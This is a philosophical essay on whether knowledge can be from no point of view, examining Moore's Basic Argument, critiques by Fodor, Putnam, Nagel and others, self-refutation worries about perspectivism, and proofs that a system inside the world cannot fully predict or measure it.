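Jerry Fodor, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, found it odd that Moore also calls such representations "subjective". What someone says with "It's raining" depends on where and when she says it, but there is a plain fact about whether it is raining there. If Moore wanted subjectivity, Fodor suggested, he should have tried "Red is warmer than green" or "Callas was better than Tebaldi", which may be true for one person and false for another, or may not be a matter of fact at all. Fodor is right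 about the word, but his objection does not undermine the test, because the test is about content and Fodor himself says that indexicals affect content. His objection also implies that a description can be perspectival without being any less objective.

### The Basic Argument

Moore argues that absolute representations are possible. He calls his case for this the Basic Argument, and its main premise the Basic Assumption. In outline it runs:

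1. Representations are of what is there anyway, and what is there is a single reality. Every true representation is true because of how that reality is. (This is the Basic Assumption.)
2. So two true representations never make conflicting demands on reality, even when nobody can join them with "and" as they stand.
3. So it must be possible to integrate them, that is, to produce a representation that conveys what makes each of them true.
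4. If the integrating representation is also from a point of view, it needs integrating in its turn with what is true from other points of view.
5. So it must be possible to convey how things are from no point of view, and absolute representations are possible.

Fodor summarises the third step by saying that one could integrate all the true perspectives "even if only by conjoining them". But conjoining fails with Ann and Karl, so integration has to be something looser. In his 2003 essay on Williams, Moore distinguishes endorsing a judgement from endorsing it indirectly. An anthropologist may understand a concept that people in another society use to evaluate each other, and see that some of their judgements amount to knowledge, without sharing the outlook she would need to make those judgements herself. Such indirect endorsement is enough for integration, so the argument does not require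 anyone to adopt every point of view in turn.

The move from the third step to the fifth is harder. Moore's example of a humid day in June and a snowy one in December shows why. On 25 December someone can say "It was humid on 25 June and it is snowing." She has conveyed what made the June remark true and what makes the December one true, but "it is snowing" is still from a point of view in time. To remove that point of view, she has to replace "it is snowing" with a statement that gives the date.

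In *Apperception and the Unreality of Tense*, Moore argues that this last replacement adds no new problem. If "It was humid yesterday" can convey what made yesterday's remark "It is humid today" true, then a tenseless sentence with yesterday's date can convey it too, unless tenseless descriptions are impossible or nobody can identify a time without using tense. The second exception might hold, he suggests, because people may be unable to explain "anno domini" in tenseless terms. He assumes here that tenseless descriptions and tenseless dates are both possible.

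The unity of reality therefore implies only that no single point of view is compulsory for stating any fact about the world. To conclude that people can do without all points of view, Moore also needs the premise that they can describe the positions within each kind of point of view without occupying any of them. Coordinates make this possible for place and time, as in the eclipse tables. Nobody has anything like a coordinate system for the points of view that come with different senses or sets of concepts, so the argument is much less secure there.

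### An impasse about one world

Moore thinks he can answer everyone who accepts the Basic Assumption. He reaches an impasse with those who reject it, because he has no more basic premise to argue from.

His best example of someone who rejects it is a philosopher who believes that tense is real in a strong sense. On this view, Tuesday's remark "It is humid today" is true because of a fact that nobody can state on any other day. Wednesday's remark "It was humid yesterday" reports, at best, a different but closely related fact. Reality then breaks up into many worlds, each with its own moment. Some facts, such as e = mc², belong to more than one of these worlds, but others belong to only one and can be stated only at that world's moment.

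In *Apperception and the Unreality of Tense*, Moore considers an argument against this view that might be drawn from Kant. Whenever a person makes a judgement, she must be able to think of it as hers. If she judges on Tuesday that it is humid and on Wednesday that it is snowing, she can recognise both judgements as her own, and it seems to follow that she can combine them into one judgement about one world. But this assumes what it is supposed to prove. She may recognise both judgements as hers and still think they answer to two different worlds, so that she can never endorse both at once. One could reply that a person who could not retain any of yesterday's judgements would not be the same person who made them. A determined believer in tense can accept this and say that, strictly, a counterpart of hers made Tuesday's judgement.

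Moore is sure this is wrong. He thinks people who reflect on their own tensed thoughts can come to see them as thoughts about one world from different positions inside it. But he concludes that nobody can argue for the unity of time, which he compares to a brute fact.

Fodor mentions another group who would not grant the assumption. According to a view he attributes to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, theories define their own concepts, and thinkers with radically different theories live in different worlds. Anyone who joined a sentence from one theory to a sentence from another would merely be equivocating. Those who hold the fact thesis, as Covoni and Rovelli do, can also reject the first step. People who believe in one common world but also say that all knowledge is necessarily perspectival have to explain which later step goes wrong.

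In *One World*, Moore says that his belief in the unity of reality is unjustifiable only by high standards, and he offers some reasons for it. He asks what would make a second, wholly unconnected world actual rather than merely possible. The philosopher David Lewis believed that there are infinitely many possible worlds, each causally isolated from the others, and that being possible just means being true in at least one of them. It follows that no two of these worlds could be actual together, a consequence Lewis said he would rather not have accepted. But Moore can find no clear account of what it would take for another such world to be actual alongside ours. This leads him to think that being real partly consists in being connected with everything else that is real, including us.

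Moore then tries to explain the connection with his "Unity Principle". If a fact can be expressed from some point of view, a second fact belongs to the same world if and only if it can also be expressed from there. Suppose our own space and time form a single world but reality as a whole does not. Then some facts must be inexpressible from any point of view from which someone can say even that Jupiter is larger than Saturn. Moore finds this deeply problematic, but he admits that he has no compelling argument for the principle. He also simply assumes that our own space and time are unified, which believers in tense deny. The essay makes clear how strange it is to reject the Basic Assumption, which is a reason to keep the assumption but doesn't prove it.

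Moore also proposes a compromise in *Points of View*. The Basic Argument would stand at the level of ordinary inquiry, but at another level all representations would be from one "transcendent" point of view, which Fodor takes to be the one we have as rational inquirers. This is a version of transcendental idealism, which began with Kant. Fodor points out that it seems to refute itself. If people cannot say anything about the world except as they represent it, they cannot say that either, because saying it requires contrasting the world as represented with the world as it is. Moore accepts this and calls the doctrine nonsense, but he thinks we can be "shown" something by our urge to assert it. This reminded Fodor of Frank Ramsey's joke, "What can't be said can't be said and it can't be whistled either," which was about Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*.

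Fodor's objection is reasonable, because a doctrine that nobody can state can't help settle a dispute. But the peace proposal is not a step in the Basic Argument, so its failure would not refute the argument. If Fodor is also right to reject the theory of meaning he blames for the whole difficulty, then the cat's long whiskers are already an example of objectivity, and the Basic Argument is unnecessary, though not mistaken.

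### Putnam's marks and noises

Putnam made a different criticism. He objected to the idea that one kind of description is absolute and the others are perspectival, without wishing to deny that there are objective facts.

Some of Putnam's objections concern Williams's list of secondary qualities. Williams endorsed an old argument that heat cannot be a physical property because it shades into pain as it increases. Putnam replies that only the sensation of heat shades into pain. Physicists have found that heat is temperature, which appears in their most fundamental theories, including quantum field theory. The word "hot" does assume a standard that depends partly on our bodies and interests, so an exact description would give a number instead. But everyday words for time must also be made more precise before scientists can use them, and nobody concludes that events do not take time. Putnam argues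 similarly that colour is a matter of how surfaces reflect light.

Moore could accept much of this. "This stone is hot" may be perspectival while "this kind of star is hotter than that kind" is not, and the distinction between perspectival and absolute survives if heat is reclassified. Williams has more difficulty because he relied on the list of primary qualities to give content to a conception that would otherwise have been empty.

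Putnam's main objection is to the theory of error. A physicist could in principle predict the marks a hand will leave on paper or the noises that will come out of a mouth. But in the vocabulary of physics she could not explain how the marks describe the Sun, just as she could not define "supply" and "demand". Unless the marks describe something, they are not a perspective on anything. The same is true of the marks that make up the absolute conception. The physicist can use optics to explain why Ermintrude makes a small image on Elmer's retina, but to explain his belief that Ermintrude looks tiny, the physicist would also need to explain what makes it a belief about Ermintrude.

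According to Putnam, Williams noticed the problem and retreated. Williams first required the absolute conception to make it possible to explain how it could itself exist. By the end of his book on Descartes, he suggested that it might be enough to make sense of how natural science can be absolute knowledge and why people cannot agree on how much else is. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he wrote that the conception would help explain to us, though not necessarily to alien investigators, how we grasp it. Putnam took this to mean that the explanation comes from our own perspective, with some help from physics. He asked whether Williams was saying that "it is just our local perspective that there is an absolute conception".

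Williams replied in a lecture published in 2000, which Putnam (2001) quotes at length in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*. He denied ever having thought that physics gives us the ultimate metaphysical truth, or that anyone could describe the world without concepts. He had only entertained the idea of a representation as independent as possible of the peculiarities of inquirers. Such a representation would not be better than others for every purpose, because to understand our own activities we need concepts rooted in our culture and history, which very different investigators might not share. So he saw no reason why philosophy should have to be part of the absolute conception.

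Putnam answered that Williams had used the idea of meaning to define absoluteness. Williams defined the absolute conception as the one on which investigators would converge, and two investigators converge when, from some time on, they both believe the same thing. But Williams was inclined to accept, from Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson, that the contents of people's minds are not fully determinate. Quine even claimed that nothing settles whether "Tabitha" names his cat or everything in the cosmos except the cat. If what someone believes depends on which scheme of interpretation we choose, then so does whether two investigators have converged, and therefore which conception is absolute. Putnam concluded that if physics is to be absolute, its words "had better objectively refer" to things.

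This argument is strong against Williams because it takes its premises from him. A defender of absolute representations can avoid it by holding that there are objective facts about what people mean. Putnam himself thought there were, and wrote that it is just as objective a fact that "the earth" refers to a certain planet as that the planet is about 93 million miles from the Sun. He therefore gives no support to the content thesis, and he said that he could not make coherent sense of Williams's notion of a perspectival truth.

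His objection about marks and noises also assumes that the absolute conception is supposed to describe the whole world, an assumption he promised to keep until Williams corrected him. Without that assumption, a physics that leaves out meaning is only partial, and what it describes could still be described from no point of view.

Moore cannot give up completeness so easily, because he believes that any fact can be conveyed from no point of view, including facts about what people think. He defends this in *The Metaphysics of Perspective* against doubts drawn from the philosopher Barry Stroud. He uses "convey" to mean a sort of implication. A full tenseless history of the world would convey what is happening now, although someone who had only that history would not know what was happening now. In the same way, he suggests, a full physical description might convey what people are thinking even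 if nobody could find it out from the description alone. He claims only that nobody has shown otherwise. The comparison is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because a reader of the tenseless history needs just one more piece of information, the present date, and it is hard to name anything similar that would let a reader of the physical description work out what someone means.

Moore has a better reply to the question about local perspectives. He grants that his claim about conveying facts is not absolute, because talk of conveying facts comes from an interpretative point of view. But he sees no reason why it should not be true. People can speak from a point of view about a description that is from no point of view, just as they can say in Spanish that a certain sentence is in English.

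### Possible and attained

Neither Williams nor Moore tried to prove that anybody already has an absolute description. In a passage included in the Philosophy Forum thread *Bernard Williams and the absolute conception*, Williams says that we need a reasonable idea of what the absolute conception would be like, but that if we have it, we need not know that we do. He thought that requiring us to know that we know is very probably asking for too much. Fodor observes that Moore wants only to establish that the goal is coherent.

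Even this modest conclusion would refute Covoni and Rovelli's claim that all knowledge is *necessarily* perspectival, provided that somebody could know an absolute representation. To refute the more cautious claim that every account people have given so far is perspectival, someone would have to give an example of one that isn't.

Some statements in astronomy come close to being from no point of view. "The earth is 93 million miles from the sun" fails because it names particular things. Stroud doubted that general terms could even imply the same fact, since saying that *some* planet of a given kind is that far from a star of a given kind leaves open which planet is meant. Moore suggests saying that *any* planet of that kind is that far from a star of that kind, where the earth and the sun belong to those kinds. This general statement covers the earth, but astronomers would have to define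 the kinds narrowly enough to make it true, and a reader who did not know that the earth was a planet of that kind would learn nothing about the earth from it.

A law of physics contains no proper names, but its concepts may still depend on our perspective, and Moore agrees with Stroud that today's physics does not guarantee otherwise. He expects absolute representations to be in physical terms, but only because he treats this as part of what "physics" means, or as an instruction to physicists. Aliens might have an equally successful physics without our concepts of mass and energy. If we had to translate their laws before adding them to ours, some of our own laws would turn out to be perspectival.

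The safest example is still "7 is prime", because it is hard to describe a creature whose true statements could not simply be added to it. But Putnam held that purely mathematical judgements are objective without describing anything. If he was right, "7 is prime" is an exception to the content thesis, because it is true and does not depend on anyone's point of view, but it is not a description of the world from no point of view.

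## Is the claim that all knowledge is perspectival itself perspectival?

Anyone who says that all knowledge is from a point of view presumably thinks she knows this, so her claim applies to itself. If it holds from every point of view, it looks like absolute knowledge, which she says nobody has. If it holds only from some points of view, people with the others can reject it.

Plato used an argument of this kind against Protagoras, whom he read as a relativist about truth. Erginel, who thinks the argument succeeds, concludes that relativism about truth either refutes itself or violates the conditions of rational discourse in some other way. Lockie (2003), in *Relativism and Reflexivity*, gives strong relativists a similar choice between making relativism the one absolute truth and saying that it is only "true for" relativists.

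The origin thesis applies to itself without difficulty, since this implies only that people inside the world came up with it. Self-application is a more serious problem for the content thesis, because if that thesis is true, its own content depends on somebody's point of view. Similarly, if the fact thesis is true, it is at best a relative fact that all facts are relative.

Even so, a claim that is true from every point of view may still be made from a point of view. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, but Ann and Karl say different things with it, and joining their remarks with "and" would only repeat one of them. A perspectivist could reply that her claim works the same way, but she would need to find something in "all knowledge is from a point of view" that changes its reference from speaker to speaker, as "I" does, and it is hard to see what that could be. Changing the claim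 to "all *our* knowledge is from a point of view" would supply such a word, but the claim would then not cover anyone else's knowledge.

### Nagel's last word

Nagel (1997), in *The Last Word*, generalised the objection. He argued that people who question the objectivity of a basic way of thinking have to rely on that way of thinking to do so. A sociologist who says that logic is merely a habit of her culture will want to give reasons and will expect her conclusion to follow from them, so she is treating logic as valid. In a passage reprinted in *Thomas Nagel on an Objective World*, he applied the idea to people who analyse truth as whatever a community accepts. Their analysis is itself an account of how the world is, so it has to compete with other accounts.

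Nagel also uses the dilemma. If "all our beliefs are subjective" is an objective claim, it refutes itself. If it is subjective, he argues, nobody has a reason to accept it, because it doesn't rule out any objective claim, even the claim that it is objectively false.

Moore reviewed the book in *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism*. He agrees with Nagel that descriptions from no point of view are possible, but he calls this dilemma facile, because "subjective" here only means "from a point of view", and subjective claims can be true and well supported from their own point of view. If there are no objective claims, the perspectivist doesn't need to rule any out. She only needs to rule out the rival claim, made from her own point of view, that some beliefs are objective, and she does. We may also be unable to leave that point of view while we think about these questions, just as we are unable to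 leave the present moment.

That still leaves the objection that people with other points of view are free to reject her claim. Moore suggests she could reply that there are no such people, because the concepts of objective and subjective may be available only from her point of view. He does not argue that this is true, but the possibility is enough to show that the second half of the dilemma does not refute her claim.

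His other main criticism is that Nagel confuses truth with objectivity. If there are beliefs that nobody can give up, and that everyone must use even to discuss them, this is a reason to call them true, but it doesn't show that they are from no point of view. Someone who believes on a Friday that it is Friday also takes her belief to be true, and so cannot treat it as a mere disposition of hers, but it is still a belief from a point in time.

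Logic seems a better case for Nagel, because nobody can argue without it. But Moore points out that even a classical logician could discuss the objectivity of classical logic by using a non-classical one. Arguing requires some logic but no particular one, so each particular logic could still be from a point of view. Moore also wishes that Nagel had tried his method on beliefs that plainly are from a point of view, such as beliefs about humour or colour. Unless the method fails there, readers have no assurance that bigots couldn't also use it to certify their deepest convictions.

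Blackburn makes a related complaint in *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word*. One can go from "2 + 2 = 4" to "it is true that 2 + 2 = 4", and then to "it is really a fact about the independent order of things that 2 + 2 = 4". Blackburn calls this series Ramsey's ladder and says it is horizontal, because the last statement adds nothing to the first. Nagel is right that nobody has a better answer to the sum, but he writes as if he had also won an argument about the order of things.

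If Blackburn is right, perspectivists who agree that 2 + 2 = 4 but add "that's just us" also have a problem, because they should be able to say what the alternative is. So Nagel's argument works against people who deny that logic or arithmetic is valid, but it does not refute those who accept both and say only that their content is from a point of view.

### Reasons that a rival would accept

Friedrich Nietzsche wrote in 1887 that there is "only a perspective seeing, only a perspective 'knowing'", and commentators have worried since at least the 1960s that this claim may itself be only a perspective. Nietzsche expected the question. He had accused physicists of reading democratic values into nature when they said that it obeys laws. He then offered his own interpretation, imagined them objecting that it too was only interpretation, and replied, "well, so much the better". Anderson (2024),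 in *Nietzschean Perspectivism*, takes him to have been objecting to the physicists' particular values, not to their having values at all.

This accepts the second half of the dilemma, so Nietzsche needs a way to persuade people who do not share his perspective. Anderson (1998), in *Truth and objectivity in perspectivism*, thinks Nietzsche's arguments rely on "internal reasons", which belong to a perspective but also have force by the standards of rival ones. A perspectivist can use such reasons to argue against dogmatists without claiming to have criteria independent of every perspective.

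An example in the 2024 article shows how this could work, although Anderson uses it to show that values influence observation. Archaeologists studying an ancient burial at Gordon Creek, in Colorado, found an unfinished projectile point, a weapon tip. In 1971 they wrote that its presence was hard to explain because the skeleton was a woman's. They thought it would make more sense if the point had been used as a knife or scraper, "typically women's tools". A critic can correct the archaeologists without first changing their views about women, because they already identify projectile points by shape, and by that standard the woman was buried with hunting equipment.

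Reasons of this kind clearly exist, and they show that "only from some points of view" does not mean "only for those who already agree". But they may not be able to establish perspectivism. Anderson describes the dispute between Nietzsche and Moore as an impasse. Moore's Basic Argument assumes that reality is unified, Nietzsche has to deny this, and Anderson says he has offered no independent argument for the denial. So on the point that decides the dispute, neither Nietzsche nor Moore has a reason that the other would accept. Nietzsche's wording of the denial is also awkward for a perspectivist. He wrote that the *total* character of the world is "in all eternity chaos", which is hard to read as one limited view among others.

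### A logic for relativists

The American philosopher Steven Hales tried to make the objection exact by treating perspectives like possible worlds. Total relativism, in his definition, says that for any proposition there is a perspective where it is true and another where it is not. Absolutism is the negation of this, so it says that at least one proposition has the same truth value in all perspectives. His argument against total relativism goes as follows:

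1. Suppose total relativism is true in every perspective. Then it is itself a proposition with the same truth value in all of them, so absolutism is true and total relativism is false.
2. Suppose instead that it is true only in some perspectives. Then there is a perspective in which absolutism is true.
3. In that perspective, it is true that some proposition has the same truth value everywhere.
4. Whatever is absolute according to one perspective is absolute. So total relativism is false in this case too.

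Kölbel (1999) rejects the last step in *Saving Relativism from Its Saviour*. Logicians accept a similar principle for logical possibility, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, because they assume that the same worlds are possible from the standpoint of every world. Perspectives need not work this way, since Karl may disagree about something even if Ann's perspective represents everyone as agreeing about it. In Hales's system, a relation called commensurability connects perspectives, and the corresponding principle for perspectives holds if this relation is symmetrical and transitive. But Hales says he invented the relation to suit the logic, so a relativist can invent a different one.

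Kölbel seems to be right, so someone who says that relativism is only relatively true does not contradict herself. Her position is still strange, because if every proposition is untrue in some perspective, there must be perspectives in which tautologies are untrue, and Kölbel doubts that anyone would be interested in them.

Hales thought that total relativism could not be saved, and replaced it with the claim that everything true is true in some perspective. In *Nietzsche's Epistemic Perspectivism*, Hales (2020) explains the difference with an analogy to possibility. "Everything is possible" is absurd, but "everything true is possibly true" is obvious, and it allows some truths to be necessary. In the same way, the new claim allows some truths to hold in all perspectives, and the claim itself can be one of them. Hales thinks Nietzsche can also say that it is true in all perspectives that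 there is no truth outside perspectives.

This is consistent, but it gives up most of what made perspectivism controversial. As Kölbel remarks, even the strictest absolutist could agree that every truth is true in some perspective, and "7 is prime" could be true in all of them. The claim that there is no truth *outside* perspectives is more substantial, but the comparison with possibility doesn't support it. That claim also differs from the content thesis, which is about the content of propositions rather than where they are true.

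Kölbel suggests that a relativist about truth should say that truth depends on a perspective and that no single perspective is the correct one. He models this on Einstein's treatment of simultaneity, in which two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference and no frame is the only correct one. Such a relativist still faces a practical form of the self-refutation objection. People make assertions so that others will believe them, and if there is no correct perspective, listeners don't seem to know what to believe. Kölbel replies on the relativist's behalf that listeners need only have reason to think that the speaker's perspective resembles theirs in the relevant respect. This explains how relativists can talk to each other and to anyone sufficiently like them, but it gives them no way to tell a listener who is unlike them that she is wrong.

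Hales also argues that some truths are relative. A review of his book *Relativism and the Foundations of Philosophy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the argument. People form philosophical beliefs by rational intuition, Christian revelation and the ritual use of hallucinogenic drugs. These methods give conflicting results, for instance about whether the mind is separate from the body, and nobody can show that one method is better without assuming that it is reliable. Hales rejects the sceptical conclusion that none of them gives knowledge. He infers that more than one does, so some philosophical propositions are true in one perspective and false in another.

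The reviewer replies that nobody can show that the senses or memory are reliable without using them either. The argument would therefore apply to everything and lead back to total relativism, which Hales considers inconsistent. The reviewer also cannot see how "the mind survives the death of the body" could be true in one perspective and false in another, since a person will either survive or not. Hales can state relativism consistently, but this objection suggests that he lacks a good argument for believing it about such matters.

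### Circles and sets

Covoni and Rovelli reject the demand for a claim that stands outside every perspective. Part 6 of their *Tractatus* defends circularity, which they describe as accounting for a phenomenon by assuming it. In their view, people can explain a perspective only from another perspective. Moving to larger and larger perspectives never ends, and leaving them all behind would require information that no physical thing carries. They apply this to physics, whose rules they call perspectival, and to their own book, which they call "just a perspective on perspectives, and as such partial".

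In support, Covoni and Rovelli point out that set theory already makes use of circularity. They cite a book by the mathematician Peter Aczel for what they call the theorem that "every graph has a unique decoration". A graph here is a collection of points with arrows between some of them. To decorate it, one assigns a set to each point, so that the set at a point contains exactly the sets at the points its arrows lead to. In symbols,

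d(g) = {d(h) : g → h}.

A point with no arrows leading out of it gets the empty set. A point with a single arrow, leading back to itself, gets a set Ω whose only member is itself, so Ω = {Ω}.

Standard set theory forbids such sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) explains that the statement about decorations is an axiom that replaces the standard one, so mathematicians adopt it rather than prove it from the usual principles. They can translate all statements about circular sets into statements about graphs in ordinary set theory and prove the translated axioms there, so the theory of circular sets is consistent if ordinary set theory is. But they can therefore also explain the circular theory in terms of a theory that has no circular sets, which is the kind of escape that Covoni and Rovelli say is impossible for perspectives.

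A worse problem with the analogy is that a network of perspectives on perspectives and nothing else would shrink to a single object. We can picture two perspectives that account for each other as two points, A and B, each with one arrow leading to the other. A's set must then contain only B's set, and B's must contain only A's. Both conditions hold if both sets are Ω, and the axiom allows only one solution, so A and B must be the same set. The same thing happens with any number of points, as long as every point has at least one arrow leading out of it.

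Other circular definitions avoid this because they contain something besides references to each other. Consider three endless sequences, defined by x = ⟨0, y⟩, y = ⟨1, z⟩ and z = ⟨2, x⟩. Each begins with a number and continues with the next sequence, and the third leads back to the first. The numbers make the sequences different. Covoni and Rovelli could say that their perspectives likewise contain values of physical variables, such as the position of a particle. This is a fair reply, but then the values distinguish the perspectives, and the circle does not explain the values.

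A consistent model also would not make a circular explanation a good one. The equation x = ½x + 1 defines x in terms of itself, and it is useful because only the number 2 satisfies it. No number satisfies x = x + 1, and every number satisfies x = x. Suppose two witnesses each say that the other is honest, and there is no other evidence about either. They could consistently both be honest or both be lying, so their statements, like x = x, don't settle the question. Anyone defending a circular explanation has to show that it rules something out, and a general theorem or axiom about sets cannot show that for an explanation of perspectives.

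Covoni and Rovelli's idea that each perspective breaks the circle "indexically" is more promising. Whoever gives the explanation starts from where she is. The hiker can work out from her own observations how the valley looks from her friend's tent, and the friend can do the same for the hiker's. Nothing is wrong with this, and it resembles Quine's view that science may study the knowers who produce it. It is a good answer to people who demand a foundation for knowledge outside all knowers, but the self-refutation objection concerns how far the claim that all knowledge is perspectival extends. Covoni and Rovelli answer that objection by calling their book a partial perspective, but then it is no longer clear why they can say that all knowledge is *necessarily* perspectival.

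### Can anyone talk about everything?

Even in circular set theory, where sets can be members of themselves, there is no set of all sets. This helps Covoni and Rovelli, who similarly say that the collection of all perspectives could not be a perspective, because no physical system embodies it and it is not a fact from any perspective.

Ismael and Price (2026), in *Against Totalitarianism*, introduce Covoni and Rovelli's *Tractatus* much as Bertrand Russell introduced Ludwig Wittgenstein's. The "totalitarianism" of their title is the idea that the world is a single totality of facts. Wittgenstein begins his book by stating this idea, but on Russell's reading, the book also implies that nobody can say anything about the world as a whole. To do so, a person would have to stand outside the world and see it as one object within something larger, and there is nothing larger. Russell compared this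 to the field of vision, which has no visible edge because nothing visible lies beyond it. The self that would view the world is also missing from it because, like the whole, the self is not one of the facts.

This reasoning depends on the comparison with sight. A person needs a position outside a valley to see all of it at once, but she can say that every lake in the valley is frozen without seeing it. Russell was unconvinced too, and suspected there must be some way to speak about the totality of things.

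Wittgenstein accepted that his own book broke the rule. Near the end he wrote that whoever understands him will recognise his propositions as nonsensical, and will use them like a ladder to be thrown away after the climb. Covoni and Rovelli borrow this image and call their own propositions senseless. But they also describe them as a useful conceptual structure, compatible with current knowledge and open to revision. This is hard to reconcile with calling them senseless, because nobody can revise a meaningless sentence in the light of evidence. A similar difficulty arises when they say that the question whether there are facts outside a perspective has no meaning. If the question is meaningless, so is the answer "no", yet their book opens by giving that answer.

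Ismael and Price also make their own argument, which draws on Wittgenstein's later work. He compared words to the handles in a locomotive cabin, which look alike but do different things. Ismael and Price treat statements as the handles and other uses of language as other kinds of control. "Be careful of tigers!" is not a statement, because you can't put "It is the case that" in front of it. But people can give the same warning by saying "Tigers are dangerous", which passes the test. Since "it is a fact that" can replace "it is the case that", there are now facts about danger.

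Ismael and Price conclude that either people added facts to the world when they invented the word "dangerous", in which case the world was not fixed in advance, or the facts were already there, along with endless other kinds that no one will ever have words for. They think neither option fits comfortably with a totality that is independent of what people do with language. They also doubt that counting only the facts of physics as "genuine" would help, because physics relies on probability, and according to a long tradition, nobody can understand probability without considering agents who have to act under uncertainty.

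The first option is implausible, since tigers killed people before anyone had a word for danger. The second is less uncomfortable than it sounds, because an endless collection can still form a totality, as the whole numbers do. To rule out a totality of facts, Ismael and Price would have to show that any such totality leaves some facts out. They say that there is surely no totality of the things people could do with handles, but they don't argue for it. A new kind of statement also doesn't have to bring a new kind of fact. Perhaps "tigers are dangerous" is true because of tigers' teeth and habits and the softness of human bodies. If so, people invented a shorter way to state facts they could already have described.

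If the argument did succeed, it would count against Williams's absolute conception, at least if that is supposed to be a complete picture of the world, but not against individual absolute representations. "7 is prime" could be from no point of view even if there were no limit to the kinds of things people can say.

Denying that there is a totality looks like making a statement about everything. Covoni and Rovelli say that there is no collection of all perspectives, but their claim that "everything that is the case, is the case from some perspective" covers all facts and all perspectives. Set theory suggests that this need not be a contradiction. "No set contains every set" is about all sets, and mathematicians can assert it without gathering them into one set. Covoni and Rovelli hint at a similar reading in a footnote, where they describe a universal as a whole that one can always extend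 by adding another particular. Their claim would then be open-ended, meaning that any fact anyone produces will be a fact from some perspective.

On this reading, perspectivists can make claims about everything without a view of the whole. But such an open-ended claim is only as strong as the reason for expecting the next case to fit, and the embeddedness argument fails to provide that reason. A single fact that holds independently of any perspective would refute the claim, so perspectivists still need to explain from which perspective 7 is prime.

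## What can a system inside the world not find out about it?

Being part of the world restricts what anyone can find out about it, even though the embeddedness argument does not establish that all knowledge is from a point of view. Some of these restrictions are exact enough to prove.

Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Classical Physics and Quantum Physics* (1950) that a calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future, however much information it has, even in classical physics, where the present state of everything fixes every later state. To make the prediction, the machine has to store a description of its own state, but storing it changes that state, so the description is out of date by the time the machine finishes it. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who tells his life in so much detail that he falls further behind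 the longer he writes.

Ten years later the physicist Donald MacKay applied a similar argument to people. Suppose a scientist could examine a woman's whole brain and predict what she will choose. If she believed the prediction, her brain would change, and the prediction might no longer be correct. The scientist could allow for this by describing the brain she will have if she believes him. But that description would be wrong if she didn't believe him, so she would make no mistake in rejecting it.

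### A box that does the opposite

Many predictions affect what they predict and can still be correct. Suppose that when pollsters forecast a turnout of p per cent, the actual turnout is 90 − p/2 per cent, because some voters stay at home to avoid the queues. A forecast of 80 would be wrong, since only 50 per cent would vote, but a forecast of 60 would be right. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, as it does here, at least one correct forecast exists.

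Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a box that does the opposite of whatever prediction is entered into it. The box has a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if they enter red, it flashes green. Anyone who can write a simple computer program can make one, and it is compatible with deterministic laws. Ismael pairs the box with the intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows all the forces and positions in nature and can calculate the entire future. If this intelligence has to enter its prediction into the box, and the box works properly, the prediction will be wrong. With 1 for green and 0 for red, the box turns a prediction x into the output 1 − x, so a correct prediction would have to satisfy x = 1 − x, which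 neither 0 nor 1 does.

More information would not help, because the prediction is one of the causes of the flash. To calculate the flash, the intelligence must first calculate what it is going to predict. More speed would not help either, because the box in Ismael's version of the puzzle waits for the prediction. Speed does matter in an earlier version by the philosopher Michael Scriven, where the device repeats the predictor's calculation for itself and the outcome depends on which of them finishes first. A bystander who sees that the intelligence is about to enter "green" can correctly predict red, as long as she keeps her prediction from the box.

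Ismael also denies that determinism implies there could be such an intelligence inside the world. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, settles what happens next, because the laws allow for another body, not on the list, that will disturb the outcome. The list settles the future only if we add that nothing else exists, and nobody inside the world can observe that. Relativity makes the problem easier to see. If the Sun flares now, the flare may disturb the hiker's radio in ten minutes, but no signal can warn her for the next eight. *Laplace Meets Gödel* (Ismael 2024) extends the conclusion to every physical theory. This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could exist in the world it predicts. The puzzle of the box doesn't depend on this argument, however, since even a predictor that had all the facts would have to enter a wrong answer.

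### Three bits and a recorder

A system inside the world also cannot fully measure the world's present state. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or random.

Imagine a world of three bits, each either 0 or 1. It has eight possible states, from 000 to 111. The first two bits are a recorder, and the third is the rest of the world. The recorder has only four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, which we can call its readings.

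The proof uses two maps. The *restriction map*, R, takes a state of the whole world and keeps only the recorder's part, so R(100) = 10 and R(101) = 10. The second map points from each reading to the one or more states of the world that the reading leaves open. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) calls this the inference map and the whole procedure "measurement from inside". Because the recorder is part of what it measures, the two maps must meet a *consistency condition*: if a reading r points to a state s, then R(s) = r. The reading 10 may point to 100 and 101, but not to 011, because in that state the recorder would read 01.

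The recorder distinguishes two states if one reading points to the first state and not the second, while another reading points to the second and not the first. The theorem now takes a few lines:

1. Take two different states of the world, s and t, with the same restriction, such as 100 and 101.
2. Suppose the recorder distinguishes them. Then some reading p points to s and not to t, and some reading q points to t and not to s.
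3. By the consistency condition, R(s) = p and R(t) = q.
4. But R(s) = R(t), so p and q are the same reading.
5. That reading would have to point to s and also not point to s, which is impossible.

The proof is hardly necessary for three bits, because four readings cannot distinguish eight states, but it becomes useful when the number of states is infinite. A pointer on a continuous scale has as many positions as there are points in a cube, so counting alone does not rule out a code that gives every state of the world its own position. The consistency condition does, as long as the pointer has the same position in two different possible states of the world.

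That last proviso matters because a law of nature could make the third bit always equal to the second. The only possible states would then be 000, 011, 100 and 111. No two of these have the same restriction, so each reading would reveal the whole world. The same would be true if the recorder had just copied the third bit into its second. But the reading 10 is the same whether or not the copying happened, so anyone who uses it to infer the third bit must already know about the copying.

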